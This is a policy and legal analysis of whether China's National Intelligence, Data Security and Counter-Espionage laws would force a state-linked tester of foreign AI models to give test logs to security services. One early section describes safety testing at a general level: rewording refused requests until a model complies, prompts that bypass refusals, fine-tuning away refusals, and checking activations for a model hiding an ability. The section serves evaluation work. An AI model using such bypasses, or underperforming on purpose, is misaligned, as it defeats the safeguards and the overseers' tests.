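# Chinese intelligence and data laws and the testing of foreign AI models

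## Who would test foreign AI models, and why Chinese law is raised

Chinese law obliges organisations and citizens to help the country's security services. Foreign governments have argued over those duties for years, mostly about telecoms equipment and personal data, and the same argument now applies to AI testing. Several governments run institutes that test the most capable AI models, sometimes before release, and in 2026 the United States and China began to discuss how such testing should work. If a Chinese body tested an unreleased American or European model, it might learn information that an intelligence service would want. The question is whether China's National Intelligence Law, Data Security Law and Counter-Espionage Law would oblige it to pass that information on.

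The most likely candidate to test foreign AI models is a state-linked tester, meaning a Chinese organization that evaluates AI models and that the Chinese state owns, funds, supervises or mandates. As of late November 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced a plan to let such a tester examine an unreleased American model, so this remains hypothetical. But talks that might lead to such a plan do exist, and terms of access are easier to settle before anyone has promised access.

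### What a government evaluator does and sees

A government evaluator tests what seriously harmful things an AI model might be able to do and how well the developer's safeguards hold. It starts with a list of dangers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* names several that worry both Washington and Beijing, including attacks on infrastructure, people using AI to help build bioweapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) getting out of control. The evaluator then designs tasks to test for each danger. For hacking, it might set up a copy of a company's network on isolated machines, plant known weaknesses in it and instruct the model to break in. It runs the task many times and counts the successes, because the same model's results can vary between attempts. To test the safeguards, it asks for things the model should refuse and rewords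 the requests until the model complies or the evaluator has no more variations to try. The results go to the developer, who can repair the safeguards or delay the release, and often to the evaluator's own government.

How much the evaluator learns depends on its access. Pre-release access lets it test a model before the public can use it. An evaluator that receives a model three weeks before launch may find a prompt that reliably gets past its refusals. Until launch, nobody outside the two organisations knows about this weakness, and if the developer cannot fully fix it, the evaluator knows how to bypass the safeguards of a product that millions of people are about to use. The evaluator also learns what the next generation of models can do before the developer's competitors find out.

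Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals, which is roughly the access a paying customer has. If the tester asks the model to find security flaws in the source code of two hundred programs, the tester learns the model's success rate and also gets a list of flaws, some of which the programs' makers may not know about. An attacker could use that list without using the model again. A large set of outputs can also be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

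White-box access also exposes internals, such as the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Testers can check the activations for signs that a model which answers a chemistry question badly still represents the right answer internally, and so may be hiding an ability. If they can alter the weights, they can also train the model to stop refusing requests and measure what it does then. The risk is that anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards. People use "white-box" both for taking a copy of the weights and for reading internals on the developer's computers, which is much less risky.

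A tester can have black-box or white-box access to a model before or after its release. Black-box testing of a model already on public sale gives a foreign state little, because it could get much the same access by having somebody open an account. The worry is therefore mainly about unreleased models, versions that the developer supplies with the safeguards switched off, and above all weights.

### A testing network without China

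Britain and the United States launched the first two government institutes for this work in November 2023, around an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. A year later, the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an international network of such institutes (the Network) in San Francisco. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

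China sent a delegation to Bletchley, led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed a declaration supporting an "internationally inclusive" network of research on AI safety. But it was not among the countries that committed in Seoul in May 2024 to building the Network, and it had no institute of its own to send to San Francisco, where a few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals. It is unclear why China stayed out. DigiChina reports private speculation that Beijing's bureaucracy had moved too slowly, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared setting up an institute and then not being invited.

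In February 2025 Beijing presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a consortium of existing research institutions under state supervision, but China remains outside the Network. In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had dropped the word in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li interprets the renamings as a retreat from the idea of shared risk and a turn towards competition. That may be right about Washington's mood, but the Network's new name still includes measurement and evaluation.

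A Chinese tester therefore has no standing route into the Network's joint testing exercises and would need an arrangement with a single foreign government or directly with a developer. China has set up its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, it started in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members and has grown to 37, most of them countries of the Global South. The Standard also reports that Australia, a founding member of the Network, agreed in November to a bilateral dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. The Australian government, like the US government, could therefore face the question of what a Chinese partner may see.

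### Where contact between Washington and Beijing stands

The American channel still matters most, because American companies build many of the models that a Chinese tester would most want to see. It opened within the two countries' trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of those negotiations, in the United States in September. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that the September talks produced a proposal for a system through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They also note mistrust between the two sides, including accusations of AI theft.

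President Trump and President Xi took up the proposal at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' statements, which nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council used "AI".

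Neither statement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which events would warrant using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the theft of a model would count and who would staff the channel on each side. His second question is also relevant to Chinese testers, since it matters a good deal whether a technical institute, a ministry or a security service runs the Chinese side.

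Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, in prepared remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York. He said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. No other official in these accounts addresses testing as directly, but his remark was one government's expectation, stated nine days before the leaders met.

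Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own account. Xi spoke about AI in general terms, saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

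The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his statement in full. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change of tone for Trump, who had long held that regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

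Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned the exchange of testing practice in the post-summit remarks reported by KJZZ and AsiaOne. It may have happened quietly, or it may take place at a later session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Meanwhile, the United States has tightened its controls on AI chips, including on renting chips in data centres outside China, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American officials therefore seem unlikely to offer a Chinese institute early access to an American model soon.

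### Exchanging methods is not giving access

Bessent's sentence is easy to misread, because evaluators can exchange best practices without access to each other's models. They might compare how they build a practice network for hacking tests, how many times they repeat a task, or how they check whether a model is performing worse than it can, all without naming a model. For years, unofficial contacts between American and Chinese researchers have produced work that did not require either side to hand over a model. China Focus describes a glossary of AI terms that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University first published in 2024 and updated in January 2026, and joint statements by scientists on dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves.

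Access, by contrast, means a login, and perhaps a version of the model with its refusals removed or a view of its internals. Some cases fall between the two. A full exchange of test questions would weaken the tests, because developers could train their models to pass them. Detailed questions about dangerous biology could themselves help someone who wants to cause harm. A government that shares test results but not the model still reveals what its country's best systems can do.

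The legal question matters less for the incident channel, and may not arise at all, because the channel runs between governments. Washington intends the Chinese state to have anything it sends through the channel, so no Chinese law has to compel anyone to hand it over. The laws matter where a Chinese tester would be expected to keep something from its own government, and that expectation arises only if the tester has access to a foreign model.

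### The laws, and two kinds of duty

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and its local bureaus make up the state security organs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 regulates how organisations handle data and requires them to cooperate when the police or the state security organs need data for national security or criminal investigations. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, gives the state security organs powers to investigate spying and requires organisations and citizens to help them.

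Arguments about Chinese law often blur two kinds of legal duty to help the authorities. A duty on request requires people to hand over information or give help once an authority asks. A duty to volunteer requires them to report information before any authority has asked. Suppose a Chinese tester discovers that an unreleased American model can write working attacks on the software that runs power stations. Under a duty on request, the tester need not do anything until a Ministry of State Security officer learns of the test and asks for the records. Under a duty to volunteer, the tester breaks the law by not reporting the discovery, even if no one has asked about it.

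The difference affects how worried a developer should be. A duty on request takes effect only if the service knows there is something to ask for and thinks it worth asking, but it can cover logs that the tester has kept for years. Deleting the logs, or never holding them, greatly reduces that risk. A duty to volunteer would routinely send every finding of the relevant kind to the state without anyone having to ask, so deleting records afterwards would come too late. One reason the distinction matters in practice is that China already has a duty to volunteer information about software flaws.

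The problem divides into three questions. The first is whether there is a duty, that is, whether these laws bind a state-linked tester and cover what it learns about a foreign model.

Even if such a duty exists, the state might go years without invoking it against a research institute. An intelligence service also may not need a legal power when the state already funds the tester and supervises its staff. China Focus observes that Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than their Western counterparts, and that this limits how far Western researchers can trust joint work. On that view, much of the worry would remain even under a favourable reading of all three statutes.

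The parties may be able to make the exact reach of the National Intelligence Law much less important by showing the tester only what the developer could tolerate the Ministry of State Security (MSS) seeing. But a tester who sees less also finds less, and with too little access the test is no longer worth running.

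## What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*) and to keep secret whatever they know of that work. Western warnings against the telecoms company Huawei often rested on this single sentence, according to *Lawfare by proxy*, an essay from Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China.

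Article 7 does not specify who may ask for help, what they may ask for or what happens to someone who refuses. Other articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) cover these points. The law has 32 short articles and took effect on 28 June 2017. The legislature amended it in April 2018 without changing the central duty. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, quotes Article 7 in the same terms and mentions revisions to two related laws in 2023 and 2024 but none to this one.

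### Who may ask, and for what purpose

If an institute in Shanghai has tested an unreleased foreign model and kept the logs, the state security organs and the intelligence units of the police and the military could use the law to get them. Article 5 calls these bodies "national intelligence work institutions" (intelligence institutions for short). They do not include science ministries or AI regulators, but Article 5 also requires other state organs to work closely with the intelligence institutions, each within its own functions. A ministry that already receives the institute's reports may therefore have to share those reports.

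Under Article 2, intelligence work is supposed to inform major national decisions, help prevent threats to national security and protect interests ranging from sovereignty to sustainable economic development. The article also invokes Xi Jinping's "overall national security concept" of 2014, which in Tanner's view brings almost any subject, including technology, within the scope of intelligence work. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a similar assessment published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, takes the economic wording as a sign that the Chinese services will probably continue economic espionage, despite agreements Xi made with the United States, Germany and Canada.

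Article 11 is narrower. It requires intelligence institutions to collect information about conduct that endangers China's national security and interests when foreign bodies or individuals carry out, instigate or fund it, or collude with people inside China. The information should serve as a basis for "preventing, putting an end to or punishing" that conduct, in the wording of Du and Yu (2020, *China Laws Portal*).

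The Shanghai logs fit Article 2 because a government deciding how to invest in AI or defend its networks would want to know what the next American model can do. They fit Article 11 less well, because a hacking test measures what a model can do, and nobody has yet used the model against China. An official could argue that building such a model is itself a threat. According to the Canadian publication, Article 11 can be stretched in a similar way. A narrow reading covers terrorists, spies and dissidents, but rules that Beijing issued in December 2017 under the Counter-Espionage Law treat "fabricating or distorting facts" that endanger state security as an espionage-related offence. If officials can apply those rules to a critical article about human rights, they could probably apply Article 11 to a cyberweapon.

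### What officers may do, and what restrains them

Article 10 lets the intelligence institutions use the necessary "methods, means and channels" at home and abroad. Article 14 lets officers invoke the general duty in Article 7 by making a request. When the institutions carry out intelligence work according to law, they may require relevant state organs, organisations and citizens to give them the necessary support, assistance and cooperation.

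An officer who wants records may not need much cooperation. Under Article 16, staff with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people and inspect or retrieve files, which would include test logs, as well as materials and other items. Article 17 lets staff requisition communications equipment, vehicles and buildings, and set up workplaces and equipment there, as long as they return everything afterwards and pay for its use and any damage. Article 15 permits technical surveillance after "strict approval procedures", which the law does not describe. Amnesty International's *Submission to the NPC Standing Committee’s Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017), a comment on the draft law, had objected to this gap and to the lack of a requirement that an independent court approve each case.

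Foreign commentators discuss Article 12 less, though it allows the intelligence institutions to form cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them without issuing an order. A service that knew about a planned test could approach the Shanghai institute beforehand, suggest tasks for the model and agree on how to receive the results. Article 9 provides for rewards for significant contributions, and Article 25 for compensation to those who lose property by helping.

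The law does limit intelligence work, though weakly. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers, or to disclose state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. But it gives foreign developers little protection against the collection of their information, because it restricts only disclosure. An officer would break the law by selling a developer's trade secret to a Chinese competitor, but apparently not by putting it in a classified report for superiors.

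Article 27 gives anyone the right to report officers who overstep their authority, forbids retaliation, and requires the authority that receives the complaint to investigate promptly and report the result. Tanner finds no procedure for suspending an improper demand during the investigation or for suing over it. He contrasts this with the United States, where companies have gone to federal court over intelligence requests and the secrecy orders attached to them. He also notes that China's Criminal Procedure Law gives people no right to silence when police question them, but he is unsure whether the Intelligence Law applies the same rule to intelligence interviews.

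### Refusing, and keeping quiet

Under Article 28, someone who obstructs lawful intelligence work may be disciplined at work on the intelligence institution's recommendation, or the police or state security organs may warn them or detain them for up to fifteen days. If the conduct is a crime, the person is prosecuted. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. The law sets no penalty for failing to come forward.

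Read alone, Article 7 could create a duty to volunteer information or only a duty to help on request, since a citizen might "support" intelligence work by contacting the MSS without being asked. But a working duty to volunteer needs some rule about what to report, to whom and by when, and the law has none. If the Shanghai institute files its logs away and nobody asks about them, it is hard to see what intelligence work it has obstructed.

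The institute's position changes once an officer makes a request. Tanner points out that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to assist. Deleting the logs after a request would presumably count as obstruction. A polite refusal might too, so a director who refused would risk fifteen days in detention without knowing whether the law had been broken.

The director would also have trouble warning the foreign developer about the request. Article 7 requires people to protect the intelligence secrets they know of, and if the request is a state secret, disclosing it to the developer falls under Article 29. So the developer could not conclude from its Chinese partner's silence that no request had been made.

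### From "enterprises" to "organisations"

The legislature published a draft on 16 May 2017 and adopted the law six weeks later. According to Carlsson, Article 6 of the draft, which became Article 7, bound state organs, the armed forces, political parties, social organisations, enterprises and public institutions as well as citizens. The final text lists only "organisations" and citizens.

Tanner sees the shorter wording as a concession. He says the drafters had to soften the requirements and be less explicit about whom they bound, and that they accepted revisions that removed the references to enterprises and social groups. He doubts that this helps companies much, because officers could still approach a company's staff as citizens. To Carlsson, by contrast, the legislature seems to have deliberately chosen one undefined word to cover every kind of organisation.

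Carlsson's reading seems to fit the wording better, since a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense. Chinese officials and lawyers also treated companies as covered during the Huawei dispute, when the argument was over what companies had to do. Tanner's comparison still shows that somebody objected to the draft and got the wording changed, so the drafters did not simply write down whatever the security services wanted. The change makes little difference to a state research institute, which either version would cover.

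The final law kept the draft's sanctions. Amnesty International found the same fifteen days' detention in the draft's articles on obstruction and leaks, and argued that such provisions would turn every organisation and individual into the government's "agents of surveillance". Tanner expected implementing regulations to provide another chance to tighten or clarify the duties, but warned that officials might keep those regulations secret. Foreign readers therefore cannot be sure that the public text contains all the rules that officers follow.

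### Offence or defence

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, thinks the law moved citizens' obligations from defence to offence. He contrasts it with the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which required people to prevent and stop spying against China. The Intelligence Law instead requires them to help China's own services gather information. Articles 2, 10 and 14 support his reading. Together they give the services a purpose as broad as informing national decisions, authority to work abroad and the power to demand help, and none of them limits such demands to countering a foreign plot.

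Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended the law in the Financial Times. He accepted that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work but wrote that it "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that national intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), which quotes his defense, argues that once Gu accepts the obligation, the only remaining dispute is when the spying may begin.

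Article 11 is the best support for Gu's view, since it directs the intelligence services towards threats from abroad and those who collude with them. But the rest of the law does not confine the services to that task, and no article contains the word "defensive". Even if Gu is right, the distinction would give an AI developer little protection. A government worried that a new American model could break into its power grid has a defensive reason to want the model's test results and to know the weaknesses in its safeguards.

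Jeremy Daum makes a more careful case for a limited reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (China Law Translate, 2024). He thinks it is far from clear that the drafters of Article 7 meant to require anyone to actively help gather or share information. His reasons are that the help must be "in accordance with law", that the law does not define "intelligence", that Article 11 gives the best indication of what intelligence work is about, and that penalties apply only to obstruction.

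These reasons vary in strength. The phrase "in accordance with law" brings in any limits in other statutes, and Daum mentions the law on personal information as a possible one. That law could protect the users of a phone app, but it would do less for an AI developer, because the records of a hacking test may contain no personal information. Article 11 sets out what the services must collect but does not limit them to it, and the power to demand help in Article 14 covers intelligence work in general.

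Daum and Tanner agree that the law leaves the word undefined. Daum sees this as a reason not to assume the worst, while Tanner thinks it widens the law's scope. Where courts regularly hear challenges to intelligence demands, they may narrow a vague term. Without such cases, the officer who makes the demand decides what the term means, at least initially, which favours Tanner's view.

Daum's strongest point is that the law does not punish people who fail to report useful discoveries, as it probably would if the legislature had wanted everyone to report them. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, claims that the Communist Party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The lack of penalties counts heavily against claims like this, and no article of the law orders anyone to steal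 anything. But Daum's point applies only to people who have not been asked for help. It does not weaken Articles 14 and 16, and Daum accepts that a direct request from a security agency would be hard to resist.

Taken together, the articles impose a broad duty on request and give only weak support for a duty to volunteer.

### The legal opinions in the Huawei dispute

The fullest argument for a narrow reading of the law is a 37-page opinion that Huawei commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Huawei submitted it in May 2018 to the US Federal Communications Commission, which was considering whether to stop carriers from spending subsidies on suppliers it judged to be security risks. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put four of the opinion's claims to other lawyers.

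Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a network. This is literally correct, as no article mentions backdoors. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it left out the ways Huawei does have to cooperate. Zhong Lun answered that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would also violate the privacy that China's constitution protects.

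The opinion also relied on the provisions that protect a company's legitimate interests. But Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request except by leaving China, and an unnamed partner at a Chinese firm told her that China had no way to litigate one. A Zhong Lun spokesperson thought the lack of precedent was normal because such cases are rare. Either explanation could account for the lack of precedent, and no published ruling shows whether courts would apply the safeguards.

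Zhong Lun also claimed that the authorities may demand help only for clear and specific counter-espionage goals. Yang replied that China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate NGO workers and Chinese employees of foreign media. Zhong Lun's remaining claim, that the law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad, concerns the law's territorial scope.

A tester would have a weaker factual case than Huawei for refusing to cooperate. To build a backdoor, a company has to do something new, secret and harmful to its own customers, and Zhong Lun could at least argue that "cooperation" does not include this. An institute with test logs on a server in Shanghai would only have to hand over what it already has. The lawyers Yang interviewed thought that requests for data stored in China would be especially difficult to refuse. Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi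 law firm told her that Huawei "cannot refuse", because companies must cooperate with national security work and investigations.

Huawei then asked Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review the opinion. Clifford Chance found that the opinion "provides a sound analysis" but added that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis, which saw the review, the firm also warned that nobody should read it as "a legal opinion on the application of PRC law". Huawei's promotional material in Poland nevertheless described the review as an independent legal opinion.

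Sinopsis also noted that Chen Jihong, one of the original opinion's two authors, is a Communist Party member with an official commendation as an outstanding lawyer. Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. The opinion may still be right, but Zhong Lun would have found it very hard to publish the opposite conclusion, so the fact that it reached this one is weak evidence.

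American academics disagreed about the substance. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote more than ten pages of analysis and did not find Zhong Lun convincing, according to his note reproduced in the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. In the same note, Clarke acknowledges that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei. Clarke had also read Clifford Chance's unpublished review and reported that it generally agreed with Zhong Lun, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

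*Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concluded that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The firm cautioned that it had read certain provisions literally, in English translation, and interpreted them under public international law, without trying to establish what they mean within the Chinese legal system. The report is therefore much more useful for judging how broadly the text could be read than for predicting how a Chinese official or judge would apply it.

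### Citizens abroad, subsidiaries and foreign firms

Article 7 imposes a duty on citizens, and Carlsson concludes that it still binds Chinese citizens who live abroad. Holding a second passport may not release them, because China does not recognise dual nationality. Carlsson gives the example of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who the Chinese authorities claim has taken back his Chinese citizenship. She adds that China's leaders tend to define who is Chinese by ancestry more than by passport. This is a claim about political attitudes, however, and the law itself uses the word "citizen".

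Whether the law covers foreign subsidiaries is less clear. Zhong Lun considered Huawei's subsidiaries to be outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. Carlsson starts from the general rule that a company's nationality depends on where its parent has its seat or does most of its business, and finds nothing in the law to prevent it from covering a whole Chinese group. She adds that jurisdiction over the subsidiary matters less because the parent company in China is certainly bound, can instruct the subsidiary to cooperate, and can make obedience easier by replacing local managers with Chinese citizens.

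Yang reports that Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in March 2019 that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. This may well be official policy, but the Intelligence Law contains no exception for help that would be illegal in the country where it is given.

The law also covers foreign firms inside China. Carlsson includes their Chinese operations but excludes their parent companies abroad. Tanner notes that Article 7 limits the duty on individuals to citizens but does not limit "organisations" to Chinese ones, and that the powers to question people and requisition property apply to individuals of any nationality. A bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, NCSC (2023), warns that China's security laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms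 in China to assist Chinese intelligence services.

An American AI company with an office in Shanghai might therefore have staff there whom the law binds, even if no Chinese institute ever tests its models. If a test were held in Singapore, a Chinese citizen who took part would still owe the duty in Article 7, and officers could question her when she came home. But they could not enter the Singapore laboratory and take the disks, as Article 16 would allow in Shanghai. They could get from her only what she remembered or had brought back.

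### Whether the wording matters

Several critics of the law think foreign lawyers have been arguing about the wrong thing. Carlsson writes that the duty to assist the intelligence services already existed in practice and that the law confirms it. Basic power relations and custom make it difficult for individuals and companies to oppose the authorities, so the law itself makes no practical difference to Chinese citizens. Sinopsis agrees that the law codified common practice, and suggests that Western governments cite it because pointing to a published statute is easier than explaining the political system or revealing classified incidents. Paul Haswell, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, told Yang that anyone who turned the state down would face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister", regardless of what any law said.

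In 2005, twelve years before the Intelligence Law existed, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo had provided information about his emails. The Canadian publication lists practices that observers had long seen before the law authorised them, including compelling citizens to cooperate and co-opting officials in other agencies. In its order against Huawei, the American telecoms regulator relied on both the legal duty to cooperate and the Chinese government's "general non-adherence to the law" (FCC 2020).

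The argument from power is persuasive about how an institute would respond to a request from an MSS officer. A state-funded institute is unlikely to refuse, and a narrow reading of Article 7 would do little to change that. But the argument is not evidence of how often officers make such requests, or of whether they would be interested in AI test results at all.

The statute is still relevant under this argument, because it gives an officer papers to show, a penalty to mention and a secrecy rule that binds everyone present. These make a request easier to carry out and harder for a foreign partner to detect. The argument perhaps matters most for the remedies that people propose. If the pressure comes from the Party's position and not from Article 7, then repealing Article 7 would not remove it, and a Chinese lawyer's assurance that the article does not cover test results would leave a foreign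 developer about as exposed as before.

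## What the Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law add

An officer who wanted the Shanghai institute's test logs could also rely on the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law or the Cybersecurity Law. Each imposes a duty to give the authorities data or technical help, and all three are more precise than Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law about what officers may demand. Chinese law also restricts what the institute may send abroad, so it might have to show its logs to the MSS and still need permission to send them to the developer whose model it tested.

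### Handing over data on request

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. For an AI tester, that includes the prompts, the model's answers, the scores, a researcher's handwritten notes and, if the developer supplied them, the weights. It does not include researchers' unrecorded memories, so an officer who wanted that information would have to question them under another law.

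The Data Security Law applies to data processing inside China, including collection and storage. If a researcher in Shanghai logs in to a model running in California and saves its answers, the saved copy falls under the law. The law covers the developer's own records in California only if the developer handles them in a way that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

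Under Article 35, the police and the state security organs may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. This removes some room that Article 7 leaves to argue about whether "support" includes giving an officer a file. Article 35 is otherwise narrower than Article 7, because it covers only data and does not mention military intelligence.

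Officers must first complete "strict approval formalities", but the law leaves the details to other state rules. It does not say who gives the approval, and it requires neither a court order nor notice to a foreign company whose information is in the files. The requirement may stop a junior officer from demanding records on his own initiative, but it does little to restrain the MSS itself, because the article does not require approval from anyone outside the service.

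Article 35 also requires officers to obtain the data "in accordance with the law". A lawyer for the institute could reasonably argue that the article therefore creates no new power and that officers need a basis in another statute. Articles 14 and 16 of the National Intelligence Law supply that basis, so the institute could still be fined under the Data Security Law for refusing.

Under Article 48, an organisation that refuses receives a warning, an order to comply and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000), and the people directly responsible may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. These are modest sums for a research institute, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine whether it complies. But Article 52 allows police penalties or prosecution where the conduct also breaks other laws, and the National Intelligence Law provides for fifteen days' detention.

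Article 38 of the Data Security Law puts some limits on the authorities. State organs may collect only the data they need for their statutory duties, and they may not leak trade secrets or confidential business information or illegally provide them to others. These limits would not stop the MSS from reading a developer's secrets, because gathering intelligence is one of its duties.

### Important data and core data

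The Data Security Law sorts data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that leaking, altering, destroying or misusing it would cause. Article 21 creates a category of "important data", which a central coordinating body and the ministries and regions list in catalogues. A stricter category, "core data", covers data on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. According to Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Data Security Law*, written when the law was new, it was unclear how a company could tell whether it held any core data.

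Article 35 applies to data of every class, so an officer does not have to wait for the logs to be classified. Classification matters more for whether the state knows the logs exist. Anyone who holds important data must regularly assess the risks and send the regulator a report stating what types they hold, how much, and what they do with it. If a ministry listed test results on advanced AI models in its catalogue of important data, the Shanghai institute would have to report that it held some.

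Such a report would not contain the test results, but the authorities would learn from it that there were results to request. The law itself does not put AI test results in either class and leaves that decision to the people who write the catalogues.

### Inspections under the Counter-Espionage Law

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) took effect on 1 July 2023 and widened the definition of espionage. Article 4 covers acts such as joining a foreign spy organisation, hacking state networks on its behalf or pointing out targets to an enemy. It also covers stealing, or illegally buying or supplying, state secrets, intelligence or "any other document, data, material or article" that concerns China's security or interests, when any foreign institution or individual is behind it. The law can therefore apply to data that is not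 secret and to foreign parties that are not spy agencies.

Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires citizens and organisations to support and assist counter-espionage work and to keep secret what they learn about it. This is close to the wording of Article 7 of the Intelligence Law, but the Counter-Espionage Law also specifies what the help involves. Under Article 25, officers may examine an organisation's electronic equipment and programs with approval from the head of a state security bureau at city level or above. They may seize the equipment if they find a danger to national security that the organisation does not remove. Article 26 lets them read and take documents, data and other materials with the same level of approval, and the organisation must cooperate.

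Both powers extend to "relevant" individuals and organisations, whether or not they are suspected of anything. This could include an institute that merely has records bearing on someone else's case. Officers can search premises under Article 28 only if they suspect a link with espionage. Article 31 requires at least two officers to carry out such measures and to show their papers. Article 32 forbids anyone concerned in an espionage investigation from refusing to provide information or evidence.

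Officers may not need to visit the institute. Article 41 requires telecoms companies, internet service providers and delivery firms to give necessary support in espionage investigations. If the institute rents storage from a cloud company that counts as an internet service provider, officers could send their demand to that company instead, and its duty of secrecy might prevent it from telling the institute.

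Under the Counter-Espionage Law, anyone who refuses to give officers data faces the fines in the Data Security Law. The state security organ can impose these fines itself, so the service that demanded the data also punishes the refusal. Intentional obstruction that does not amount to a crime can bring a warning or up to ten days' detention, and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan.

The law offers a remedy that Tanner could not find in the Intelligence Law. Before imposing a penalty, the state security organ must state its reasons and hear the other side. The person or organisation may then ask for an administrative review and, if that fails, sue. The remedy covers penalties and compulsory measures, which probably include the seizure of equipment. A successful lawsuit might get the institute's computers or money back, but by then officers would have had ample time to read the files.

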